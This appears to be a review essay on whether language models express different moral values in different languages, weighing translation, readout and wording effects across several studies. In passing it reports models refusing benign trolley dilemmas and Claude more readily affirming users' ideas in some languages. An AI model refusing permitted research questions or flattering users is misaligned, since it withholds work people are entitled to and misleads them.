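The multitude hypothesis is that a model has different values in different languages. Researchers were testing it before chatbots became popular. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, studied three early multilingual models that could fill in a missing word but not hold a conversation. They rewrote questions from two international surveys as sentences with a gap and translated them into 13 languages. They then measured, for example, how much more likely a model was to fill the gap with "important" than "unimportant" in a sentence about having time for home life. On the World Values Survey, between 42% and 51% of language pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But the scores did not correlate significantly with the survey answers of people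 in the matching countries. The differences between languages also varied from model to model, even though two of the models were both trained on Wikipedia.

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared one multilingual model, XLM-R, with five models that each knew a single language: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English or German. To score a verb, they put it into questions such as "Should I …?" and located the resulting vector on the line along which good and bad actions differed most. The scores in two languages correlated at 0.89 on average inside XLM-R, and at 0.90 between the single-language models. Five separate models are a multitude in the literal sense, yet their scores matched as well as those of one model in five languages. A high correlation between languages is therefore weak evidence that a model has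 one set of values, at least when the test consists of short, clear-cut phrases. (All six models had received extra training on versions of the same English dataset, which may have made them more alike.)

Hämmerl and colleagues examined the pairs of translated film subtitles whose scores differed most and found mainly mistakes. XLM-R gave the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. The English translation scored −0.69. These early models did behave differently in different languages, but much of the difference came from mistakes about word meanings.

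### How training text could carry values

The case for the multitude view rests on what a language model learns to do, which is to continue a text as its author might have. People who write in Hindi and people who write in English differ, on average, in what they think about parents, work and religion. Arora and colleagues argue that such values show in what people write, so a model trained on many languages should pick them up. The language of a question is then a clue to who is writing, and the model's answer depends on it:

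P(answer | language) = Σ P(group of writers | language) × P(answer | group of writers)

Suppose that 80% of one group of writers think adult children must care for an ailing parent, and 40% of a second group do. The first group writes three quarters of the Hindi text and one quarter of the English text, and the second group writes the rest. A model that predicts both languages accurately will say yes 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% of the time in Hindi, and 50% of the time in English. This gap appears even though the model understands the question perfectly in both languages, and a better predictor would only reproduce it more exactly. So the multitude view, unlike the convergence view, gives no reason to expect that scale alone will bring the languages together.

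Instruction tuning pulls answers in every language toward the ones the developer prefers. Defenders of the multitude view would still expect the original differences to survive on questions the developer's guidelines don't cover, which fits Labat and colleagues' results on work and family duties. They would also expect differences to survive in languages with few tuning examples. But defenders of the convergence view would expect differences there too, since those are mostly the languages that models understand worst. Finding that Swahili or Tamil stands out therefore doesn't favour either view.

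A better test is to change the text a model learns from and see whether its answers change. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for politics in *State media control influences large language models*. They first showed that training datasets contain material scripted and coordinated by the Chinese state. They then trained an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on more of this material, and its answers about Chinese institutions and leaders became more positive.

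The team also asked GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, questions about 38 countries, in English and in each country's main language. Each country chosen is home to at least 70% of that language's speakers. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, an account of the research for general readers, the less open a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language favoured those in power more than the English answer did.

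The training experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, and the audit suggests that it still operates in a recent commercial model. Neither shows how much of the variation in moral verdicts the mechanism explains. A government can fill a language's newspapers with praise for its leaders, but nobody runs a comparable campaign about trolley problems or broken promises, so the training text probably influences answers to those questions less strongly and less uniformly.

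### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of moral verdicts across languages, testing 19 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages. They presented each dilemma in both possible orders, for a total of 98,440 items. Every item follows the Moral Machine's format, with a choice between two groups of one to five characters, such as a boy and an elderly man. The 18 types of character include doctors, athletes, criminals, a pregnant woman, dogs and cats. Unlike the original Moral Machine, the text doesn't mention swerving, because the models reacted to the word itself.

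The result for each model in each language is a profile of six scores, one for each of the Moral Machine's six attributes of the characters, such as the share of relevant dilemmas in which the model spares humans over pets. Jin and colleagues then compute the distance between the model's scores m and the human scores h, which they call misalignment:

misalignment = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + (h₂ − m₂)² + … + (h₆ − m₆)²]

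Misalignment runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A model that differs from people by 25 percentage points on every attribute has a misalignment of √(6 × 0.25²), or 0.61. The average across languages, which gives more weight to those with more speakers, was below 0.6 for only three models: Llama 3.1 70B (0.55), Llama 3 70B (0.56) and Llama 3 8B (0.57). GPT-4o mini had the highest average, at 1.45.

GPT-4o mini did so badly largely because its choices were so consistent. For example, it spared humans over pets every time, whereas people were more divided. If three quarters of people would spare the younger group, a model that always spares it matches the majority in every dilemma but is still 0.25 away from people on that attribute. Misalignment therefore reflects both disagreement with people and a lack of variety in the model's answers.

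Models also declined to answer some of the dilemmas. Refusals were more common in newer versions and on sensitive attributes such as gender, so the scores for those attributes are based on fewer answers.

#### Which languages went together

To see whether languages form groups, Jin and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts profiles into a chosen number of groups by similarity. For Llama 3.1 70B they chose four groups. In one, which includes Georgian, Filipino, Hausa, Tamil and Yoruba, the model sometimes spared pets over people, while in the other three it always spared the people. In another, which includes Hungarian, Kazakh, Thai and Zulu, it spared the fitter people only about half the time.

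A defender of the multitude view could interpret these results as four value profiles. But the pet-sparing group may partly reflect confusion, since most of its 24 languages have little text online, and a model that mixes up the two sides of a dilemma will sometimes spare the pets by mistake. A shortage of text can't explain why Dutch is also in this group.

The groups also change from model to model. English and Chinese are in the same group for Llama 3.1 70B but in different groups for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If each language's text carried strong norms, one would expect some of the same groupings to recur, even though developers use different training data. Serbian and Bosnian are in different groups for all three models, which is odd because their speakers understand each other easily. The two communities may write different things, but differences in script or in the machine translation could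 produce the same split.

Jin and colleagues found no link between how misaligned a model is in a language and how many people speak that language. The correlations for the 19 models ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant. They take this as evidence against a "language inequality", meaning worse alignment in languages with fewer resources. It also seems to be evidence against the idea that poor comprehension explains the differences between languages.

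However, a language's number of speakers is a poor proxy for how much text it has. Bengali has more speakers than German, but in 2022 Arora and colleagues counted about 2.7 million Wikipedia articles in German and about 120,000 in Bengali. Also, misalignment measures how far a model's verdicts are from people's, so it can be similar across languages even when the verdicts differ.

### Little change with size

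This study is one of the few that compare scale directly, because five of its model families include more than one size. The table gives each model's language sensitivity, where a higher score means a wider spread across the 107 languages.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Change from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7, 13, 70) | 19.8 | 21.0 | 18.5 | −1.3 |
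| Llama 3 (8, 70) | 14.9 | – | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8, 70) | 19.9 | – | 18.0 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9, 27) | 22.9 | 24.7 | 21.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 2 (7, 72) | 22.2 | – | 21.1 | −1.1 |

Making a model about ten times larger changed its score by less than two points in every family. The score usually fell, which slightly supports the convergence view, but in the two families that included a middle-sized model, that model scored highest. The choice of family mattered far more. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same developer and the same number of parameters and were released a few months apart, yet their scores differ by five points.

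Even in these comparisons, the models may differ in more than size. Jin and colleagues ran the largest Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen models in compressed 8-bit versions, and the identifier they list for the smallest Gemma belongs to the first generation, not the second. Neither difference is likely to hide a large effect of size, but either could easily account for a one-point change.

#### What the scores measure

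Language sensitivity probably measures the spread of the profiles, as its formula implies, rather than the spread of misalignment, as the accompanying text implies. For Llama 3.1 70B, Jin and colleagues list the misalignment in eleven languages, from 0.37 in Luxembourgish to 0.68 in Spanish. The standard deviation of these values is 0.09, or 9 percentage points, which is half the sensitivity of 18.0 in the table, though eleven languages are a small sample. If the score does measure the spread of the profiles, a score of 18 means that a typical language lies about 7 points from the model's average on each of the six attributes (18 divided by √6).

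Jin and colleagues ran the models at a setting that always picks the likeliest word, so the study has no baseline for random variation, and it is unclear how much of that spread is due to language. They also tested five paraphrases of the opening sentence on Llama 3 8B and 70B in 14 languages, but did not compare the results with the spread across languages. For 75.9% of the dilemmas, at least four of the five paraphrases led to the same verdict. Pairs of paraphrases led to the same verdict 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56.

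By a rough estimate, rewording alone would account for about a third of the squared spread in the two Llama 3 models. If two paraphrases give different verdicts on 19% of dilemmas, the variance that rewording adds to a single verdict is half of that, or 0.095. If the 460 dilemmas are split evenly among the six attributes, each attribute has about 77, so rewording would give each score a standard deviation of √(0.095 / 77), or 3.5 percentage points. Over six attributes this comes to 3.5 × √6, or about 8.6 points, on the scale where the two models score about 15. Because variances add, rewording's share of the squared spread is (8.6 / 15)².

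That estimate assumes that a paraphrase flips each verdict independently. The share would be larger if a new opening sentence pushed many verdicts the same way, or if translating the whole text affected the model more than changing one sentence does. Most of the spread could still be a real effect of language, but a reader who takes the scores at face value will overestimate that effect.

Llama 3 70B was more consistent across paraphrases than the 8B model, but its profiles varied slightly more across languages (15.3 versus 14.9). The part of this variation caused by language may therefore have grown with size in this family, though the difference is too small to rely on.

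### The Moral Machine in its own ten languages

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) avoided machine translation by using the Moral Machine's own texts in ten languages. They generated 6,500 dilemmas with the website's code, told each model that it was a self-driving car, and asked it to choose between two scenarios by answering only "1" or "2". Native speakers translated the instruction.

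The researchers tried twelve models but had to drop five. The three Llama 2 models refused to answer any of the dilemmas, and the two larger Falcon models rarely replied in the required form. Three more, Falcon 7B and two MPT models, chose more or less at random in every language. That left Llama 3 in two sizes, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now long out of date.

The preferences of these four models did depend on the language. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally was much stronger in Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean taken together. Its odd preference for saving the smaller group was weaker in those four languages than in the others.

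The larger model had stronger preferences. On the Moral Machine's scale, where 0 means indifference, the average strength of a preference was 0.06 in Llama 3 8B and 0.26 in Llama 3 70B, close to the human figure of 0.27. Differences between groups of languages were also easiest to measure in the 70B model. A model that chooses almost at random has almost no preferences that could vary by language, so greater scale could make differences between languages visible for the first time. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but this is one way scale might favour the view that each language brings out its own values.

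But the direction of the preferences in this experiment is a serious problem. Llama 3 70B preferred to save fewer people over more, and pets over humans. Yet when Jin and colleagues tested a model of the same name and size, it spared humans over pets 94% of the time and the larger group 83% of the time.

One possible explanation is that the numbered scenarios describe who will die, so a model that answered with the number of the group to save would appear to have chosen to kill that group. Vida and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but they noticed a similar conflict between their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and those of an earlier study in English, and suspected that the wording of the instructions caused it. If a model can misinterpret the task this badly, some of the differences between languages may come from how it interpreted the instructions in each one.

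Vida and colleagues expected each model to learn the preferences of each language's speakers from its training text. None of the models reproduced the human clusters, and the researchers call this their most surprising result.

### A questionnaire with a hundred repeats

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages, using its official translations. Psychologists use this questionnaire to measure how much people value six things: care for others, equality, proportionality (rewards that match effort), loyalty, authority and purity. It has 36 statements, each rated from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Aksoy ran each test 100 times, and repeated runs can show whether a difference between languages is larger than chance variation.

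The differences Aksoy found between languages were far too large to be noise. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.60 on care in Arabic and 4.99 in French, a gap about five times the larger of the two standard deviations between repeats (0.27 in Arabic and 0.05 in French). This is much stronger evidence than the trolley scores that each language brings out its own values, because Aksoy measured how much the scores varied between repeats. Aksoy also found no sign that the models simply reproduced the English profile in the other languages.

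Whether the gap is about care is less clear, because GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed more with nearly everything in some languages than in others. A simple correction is to subtract the model's average over all six moral foundations in each language, which leaves the weight it gives to care relative to the other five.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arabic | Spanish | English | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
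| Care | 3.60 | 3.90 | 4.92 | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| Average of all six foundations | 2.84 | 2.77 | 3.88 | 3.95 | 4.29 |
| Care minus the average | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.70 |

The gap between Arabic and French shrinks from 1.39 to 0.28. Spanish goes from one of the lowest scores to the highest, and Russian from the joint highest to the lowest. The correction is only approximate because the French and Russian scores are already close to the scale's maximum of 5. Most of the difference between languages here comes from how readily the model rates statements as describing itself. That might reflect the translated answer options, or a tendency the model learned from each language's text, but it isn't a difference in moral priorities. This matches what Li, Kang and De Bie found in Reddit disputes.

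GPT-4o mini, the newer of the two OpenAI models, had averages from 3.25 to 3.93 across the eight languages, a narrower range than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2.77 to 4.29. But its scores were more spread out in some languages than in others. In English they ran from 2.79 for equality to 4.90 for care. In Arabic all six lay between 3.46 and 3.92, and the Farsi scores were almost as close together.

GPT-4o mini scored higher on equality in Arabic than in English, which, taken literally, means it was more egalitarian in Arabic. But in Arabic it also agreed slightly more strongly that rewards should match effort. Some people hold both views, but when a model rates six different kinds of statement almost equally, its ratings may depend little on their content. This interpretation fits the convergence view, because it treats the Arabic profile as a failure to tell the statements apart.

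Aksoy reports that language had a statistically significant effect on all six foundations. The 100 repeats make such tests very sensitive, but they all use the same 36 statements in the same translation. They show that the model reliably answers this questionnaire differently in Arabic and French, but can't establish that it would do so with other statements about care.

### Claude in twenty languages

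Questionnaires and trolley problems differ greatly from what people ask chatbots. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) provides newer evidence from real use. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given its model Claude a task with no single right answer, such as deciding whether to take a new job. The sample covers three versions of Claude (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most common on its site, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of version and language.

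An automated tool based on Claude marked each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. Anthropic then reduced the list to four axes, based on which values tend to occur together. One runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution about possible harm. The others run from warmth to rigour, from depth to brevity, and from candour about uncertainty to polished execution. To avoid measuring differences between users, Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

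Claude's responses still differed by language after these adjustments, most of all on the axis from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and more often affirmed the user's ideas and work. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

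These models are much more capable than those in the trolley and questionnaire studies, so the result counts against the view that capable models behave identically in every language. However, the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. The Decoder, a technology news site, also points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so the labelling model came from the same family as the models under study, and that Anthropic tested for language bias in the labels without ruling it out completely. If the labelling model labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, part of the difference between languages comes from the measurement.

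Conversations in different languages also differ in ways that adjusting for topic doesn't capture. Two requests for feedback on a business plan fall in the same category, but one plan may be better than the other. Earlier research by Anthropic found that Claude tends to mirror the values a user expresses. Adjusting for users' values should remove much of this effect, but only to the extent that the labelling tool identifies those values equally well in every language.

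#### Different verdicts or different manners?

Anthropic's analysis records the values a reply expresses, not its verdict. Many of those values, such as encouragement, brevity and playfulness, concern the manner of an answer. Claude could tell a Hindi speaker gently, and a Russian speaker bluntly, not to leave a steady job. The two replies would be far apart on the axis from warmth to rigour but give the same verdict. Speakers of different languages also expect different tones, so a model that is gentler in one language may just be following its norms of politeness.

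Some of the behaviour is harder to separate from the verdict. If a model affirms a plan in one language and challenges its assumptions in another, two people can come away with different ideas about whether to go ahead. Anthropic gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker show Claude the same business plan and form different impressions of its quality. The company hasn't yet measured how such differences affect users. Any effect on verdicts should appear mainly in closely balanced cases.

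Separating Claude's tone from its verdicts would take a different study design. Researchers could give Claude the same closely balanced requests in each language and record its recommendations separately from its tone. If the recommendations matched, the differences in warmth would be stylistic. If they diverged mainly in the languages where Claude is warmest, and always toward what the user hoped to hear, the warmth would be affecting the verdicts too.

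Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences, but suggests two possibilities. Some languages have much more training data than others, and training Claude to express consistent values may work better in those. The kind of text may also vary, with professional writing making up a larger share in some languages. The second is a version of the training-text explanation, but it doesn't require that speakers of each language have different values. A model could learn a brisk, businesslike manner in a language because much of its training text in that language came from businesses.

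## The view that much of the difference lies in how answers are read

A third view holds that many apparent differences between languages come from the readout, the rule researchers use to infer a verdict from a model's reply. A readout might use the reply's first word, the letter of the chosen option or the meaning of the whole sentence. In these cases, the model would judge the story the same way in both languages but give its answer in a different form, leading the researcher to record a different verdict.

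If this view is right, the differences should shrink when researchers ask the same question in several ways and average the results. They should also depend heavily on the question's format, which has nothing to do with anyone's values.

### Yes and no after a negative question

Suppose a model disapproves of what someone did, and a researcher asks, "Do you not agree with what he did?" In Japanese the model can answer "hai" (yes), meaning that it does not agree. In English it may answer "no" to express the same disapproval, because "yes" can mean that it agrees. A researcher who counts every yes as agreement and every no as disagreement will then record opposite verdicts for the same judgment.

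*A Question-Answering System in Negative Questions of English, French and Japanese* (Kameyama, 2013) gives the example "Can't you speak English at all?" A Japanese speaker who can't speak it will answer "hai, hanasemasen", literally "yes, I can't speak it", while an English speaker would normally answer "no, I can't". French and German have separate words for contradicting the negative, "si" and "doch".

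English usually follows what linguists call a polarity-based system, in which "yes" goes with a positive sentence and "no" with a negative one. In a truth-based system such as the Japanese one, "yes" confirms what the question suggests, even if that is negative. Vanek and Zhang (2023), in *On truth and polarity in negation processing*, cite a survey that counts 44 languages as truth-based and 49 as not. They describe an experiment in which people learned that a man had stolen a duck and then answered "Didn't he steal a duck?" English speakers mostly answered "yes" and Mandarin speakers mostly "no".

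Speakers don't follow these systems strictly. Goodhue and Wagner report in *Intonation, yes and no* that, at least in American English, "yes" in reply to "Isn't Jane coming?" can only mean that she is coming. After "Is Jane not coming?", speakers can use "yes" or "no" for either answer. Kameyama found that nine of fifteen English speakers accepted "No, I did" as a reply to "Didn't you lift a finger to help him?" Catalan is usually classed as polarity-based, but González-Fuente, Tubau and colleagues (2015) report in *Is there a universal answering strategy for rejecting negative propositions?* that its speakers use both words both ways. They mark the difference by intonation, which a written reply lacks.

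### One story, many questions

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, published in October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested how such conventions affect current models. They collected 1.1 million replies from three Claude models (Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 luna), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The models judged up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French. Most of the stories come from a standard psychological set with published human ratings of wrongness. The researchers varied three things:

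| | Versions |
|---|---|
| Question form | Plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), alternative ("wrong or right?") and or-not ("wrong, or not?") |
| Answer format | A free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter standing for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did" |
| Readout | The opening word or letter under a fixed rule, or the whole sentence as classified by another model |

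The classifier was Claude Sonnet 5. Native readers of four of the languages agreed with it on 95.5% of 400 replies, and every disagreement was about whether the reply took a side at all. No native readers checked the Korean or French replies.

The researchers also asked every question in two opposing wordings, such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" Take "it was wrong" as the reference judgment. Let q_p be the share of replies that assert it when the question contains the word "wrong", and q_np the share that assert it when the question contains "right" instead. Then

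judgment: s = (q_p + q_np) / 2

wording bias: b = (q_p − q_np) / 2

Replies that take no side don't count. A negative b means that the model prefers to answer "no", since it condemns the act more readily when "no" is the way to do so. Here is an invented example for one story:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "Was it wrong?" Share answering yes (q_p) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| "Was it right?" Share answering no (q_np) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
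| Judgment (s) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wording bias (b) | −0.05 | −0.20 |

A researcher who asked only "Was it wrong?" would conclude that the model usually condemns the act in English and usually excuses it in Chinese. Asking only "Was it right?" would make the model look harsher in Chinese. Averaged over both questions, its verdict is the same in the two languages, and the only difference is that it tends more towards "no" in Chinese.

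The method has a weakness, because "right" and "wrong" are not exact opposites. Someone who thinks that taking the last biscuit was neither right nor wrong can answer "no" to both questions without any bias. Huang and colleagues found that the preference for "no" was stronger on acceptable stories than on serious violations, so some of it may be a real judgment of this kind. Two noes still average to a sensible score of 0.5.

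### The same replies read twice

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Huang and colleagues, who read the same replies both by their opening yes or no and by the full sentence. The two readings gave opposite verdicts in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The profiles they produced correlated at 0.99 for plain questions but only 0.67 for negative ones. Because the replies were identical, the model's judgment can't have changed between the readings.

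The full sentences were also more reliable than the opening yes or no. After negative questions, their profiles correlated at 0.94 with those from free sentences, where the model didn't have to start with yes or no. When the researchers used stronger judge models to settle conflicts between the opening word and the sentence after negative questions, the judgments matched the sentence at least 93% of the time.

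No simple correction would make the opening word of a reply reliable. In English, models followed the polarity-based rule in 99% of replies to questions such as "Don't you think it was wrong?", but in only 22% of replies to questions such as "Do you not agree?" For questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", they did so in 97% of replies in English and 21% in Chinese. Reversing every answer in Japanese wouldn't fix the scores, because models differed on the same question. When asked "Do you not oppose it?", Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly followed one system, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral mostly followed the other.

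However, these results can explain little of the evidence described so far, because most of it doesn't come from negative questions. Barmettler asked for a plain yes or no on each referendum proposal, Labat and colleagues used multiple choice, and Aksoy used ratings. For plain questions, the 3.3% is too high, since the stronger judge models sided with the opening word in about half of those conflicts. The other ways of asking and reading gave similar profiles, with median correlations of at least 0.90. So for ordinary questions, the view has to rely on habits that affect the whole reply, not just its first word.

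### Habits in ordinary questions

Such habits exist and can be large. With plain yes/no questions, b was negative for every model in every language, and averaged −0.11. Since b is half the gap between the two wordings, models were on average 22 percentage points more likely to make the same judgment when they could do so by answering "no". The gap was about 10 points for the two GPT-6 models and 38 for Qwen. When models chose between labelled statements instead, changing the language moved a model's score on a story by an average of 10 points.

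More than half of the variation in the bias b was specific to combinations of model and language, so a researcher can't measure b in English and subtract it from results in other languages. Such a bias could explain Llama 4 Maverick's 94% yes-rate on Swiss referendums in Italian. Barmettler asked about each proposal in only one wording, so his data can't show whether it does.

When choosing between two labelled statements, models also slightly favoured the second (by 0.05 on the same scale as b) and the one that repeated the question's term (by 0.08, though by 0.20 for Mistral). Shuffling the options removes only the preference for the second statement.

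An earlier study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), found a less consistent pattern. It tested five now-outdated models on legal questions, such as whether a contract clause was valid. In English, replacing "valid or void?" with "Is this clause valid?" made every model more likely to reject the clause. In German and Polish, the same change made some models more likely to reject it and others less likely. But the English questions came from seven tasks and the German and Polish ones from a single task each, so the difference may be due to the tasks rather than the languages.

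The counts for "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" don't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" in English whatever it means. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option ("valid", in this example) 2,915 times in the neutral format, so consistent answers to the "disagree" questions would have included the same number of noes. It answered "no" only 1,390 times, and the other four models also fell short. Braun instead compared the noes with how often each model had chosen the *other* option. The models seem to have become less likely to endorse the option named in the question, which is different from preferring the word "no".

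Separating the two requires a more elaborate design. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on 20 dilemmas in English, over 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma offered a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. The prompt listed "yes" first in some trials and "no" first in others. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning chose the greater good 91 percentage points less often when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the words themselves and 21 to their order, which implies a gap of 49 points with "no" first. These estimates rest on fewer usable replies than planned, but they show that a single yes/no question can badly misrepresent a model even within one language.

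GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no such gap. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels, the model strongly favoured the affirmative verdict, by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The ordinary yes/no test had not shown this preference at all.

These habits affect close calls most. Huang models the probability of choosing the greater good as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/w))

where θ is the model's underlying leaning from −1 to 1, m is the pull of the wording, and w describes how gradually its answers change as its leaning changes. Suppose m and w are both 0.2. If the model is evenly torn (θ = 0), the two wordings give 73% and 27%. If it leans heavily to one side (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%. A habit that is stronger in Hindi than in English would therefore change verdicts mainly on closely balanced questions. Real but slight differences in values would do the same, so the concentration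 of disagreement on such questions doesn't favour either explanation.

### What remains after careful reading

Huang, Lu and Cai's averaging over wordings and option orders removes much of the effect of these habits. What remains is a test of whether a model resembles itself in another language. The results depend on the answer format:

| | Labelled statements | Free sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same model in two languages | 0.88 | 0.90 |
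| Correlation, two models in the same language | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Average difference per story, same model in two languages | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Average difference per story, two models in the same language | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Profiles closest to the same model in another language | 39 of 48 | 15 of 48 |

For the last row, Huang and colleagues took the 48 profiles (eight models in six languages), subtracted each model's average and the shared pattern, and checked which other profile each one resembled most. Five of the 47 others belong to the same model, so about 5 of the 48 profiles would be matched to their own model by chance.

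With labelled statements, most models are recognisable across languages, with 39 of the 48 profiles matching. With free sentences, only 15 match, although the raw correlations are slightly higher. The researchers suggest that free sentences give less detailed scores, because 81% of them were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49% for labels. Label scores may also reflect indecision. Changing the evaluative term in the question substantially changed the label choices 27% of the time, but the free-sentence verdicts only 8% of the time. An intermediate label score can therefore mean that the model's choices changed with the wording, and the 39 matches may partly reflect which stories each model answers inconsistently.

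The differences between languages that remain after this procedure are too large to be random variation. When the researchers ran prompts three times, the free-sentence verdicts disagreed in 2.5% of cases for plain questions and 4.0% for negative ones. With two possible verdicts, two of the three pairs of runs differ whenever the three disagree, so any two runs differ about 1.7% of the time for plain questions. A story's score is an average of such verdicts, so chance should move it by no more than about 0.017. Changing the language moved it by 0.07, though some of that may come from the machine translation of the stories.

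With free sentences, switching from English to Japanese changes a model's verdicts by 0.07, nearly as much as the 0.09 change from switching to a competitor's model in the same language. This is mainly because the models are so alike.

The shifts are also uneven across stories. On the 46 stories for which every model had a usable free-sentence score in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, the average shift between languages was only 0.015. Most of the movement must come from the other stories, where at least one model often declined to take a side. About 15% of free sentences took no clear side, and the scores leave these out. If a model condemns an act in English but hedges in Japanese, a user will notice a difference that the 0.07 figure doesn't include.

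### Why these models can't show the effect of size

The models differed widely in how similar their profiles were across languages. After the same adjustment, the correlations between a model's profiles in two languages ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol, from 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen3.8-27B, and from about zero to 0.54 for GPT-6 luna.

The results don't establish that scale explains sol's consistency, because Qwen is the only one of the eight models whose name discloses its size, at 27 billion parameters. The settings also differed, with sol using a little reasoning and luna and Qwen using none. In Huang's English experiments, reasoning shrank Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap by about 70 points. Huang found that neither release date nor scale explained which models had which biases, though the developers of those models don't disclose sizes either.

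A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model's verdicts changed much between languages. The adjustment removes everything the models share, so little except noise remains for a model that nearly always agrees with the others. Sol and luna also had the same small preference for "no", so that preference can't explain why one was so much more consistent than the other.

### Noise and translation in Reddit disputes

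Models' verdicts vary more between repeated runs when the stories are longer and messier. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 English posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged each post three times, choosing among five verdicts such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". The three verdicts differed on 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3.

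Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. These edits probably have some effect, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the changes as within the noise. Their average noise floor of 8.3% counts any disagreement among three runs, whereas the 7.5% compares one new run with the usual verdict. With two possible verdicts, a repeat of the unedited post would differ from the usual verdict between a third and two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree, or roughly 3% to 6% of the time. Translation changes every word of a post, so a flip rate of 7% or 8% between languages would be weak evidence that the language itself matters.

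The format of the answer had a larger effect. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Both figures would be lower for typical posts, because the sample had equal numbers of each kind of verdict and so over-represented the least stable kinds.

When the models received only the story, without being asked to judge it, 55% of their verdicts differed from those they gave in the usual format. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. Huang, Lu and Cai found that free sentences and labelled statements give similar profiles, but their models still had to answer a moral question. Models that see only a story tend to offer sympathy and advice. Reading a model's full-sentence answer to a moral question therefore recovers its verdict but doesn't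 predict what it will tell a user who hasn't asked for one.

In an early cross-language comparison of such posts, *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) gave five models 847 posts in English and in a Chinese translation. On the 454 posts where the Reddit community had blamed the narrator, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 blamed the narrator over 20% less often in Chinese, while Claude 4.0 Sonnet was stable. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference is random variation between runs.

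Noise is still an unlikely explanation, because random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out. Qwen 3 blamed the narrator in about 254 of these posts in English, so even a relative fall of 20% would be about 50 fewer posts. If its verdicts were as inconsistent as DeepSeek V3's, about 61 would change at random, but the net change would rarely exceed 16.

However, a stronger preference for answering "N" in Chinese could produce the whole shift. The prompt asked only whether the person had "acted like an asshole" and required the answer "Y" or "N", so this preference would make Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 look more lenient without any change in their verdict on the narrator. Asking the same models in both languages whether the narrator had behaved acceptably, so that "Y" was the lenient answer, would have distinguished greater leniency from a preference for "N".

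## Does disagreement between languages shrink as models grow?

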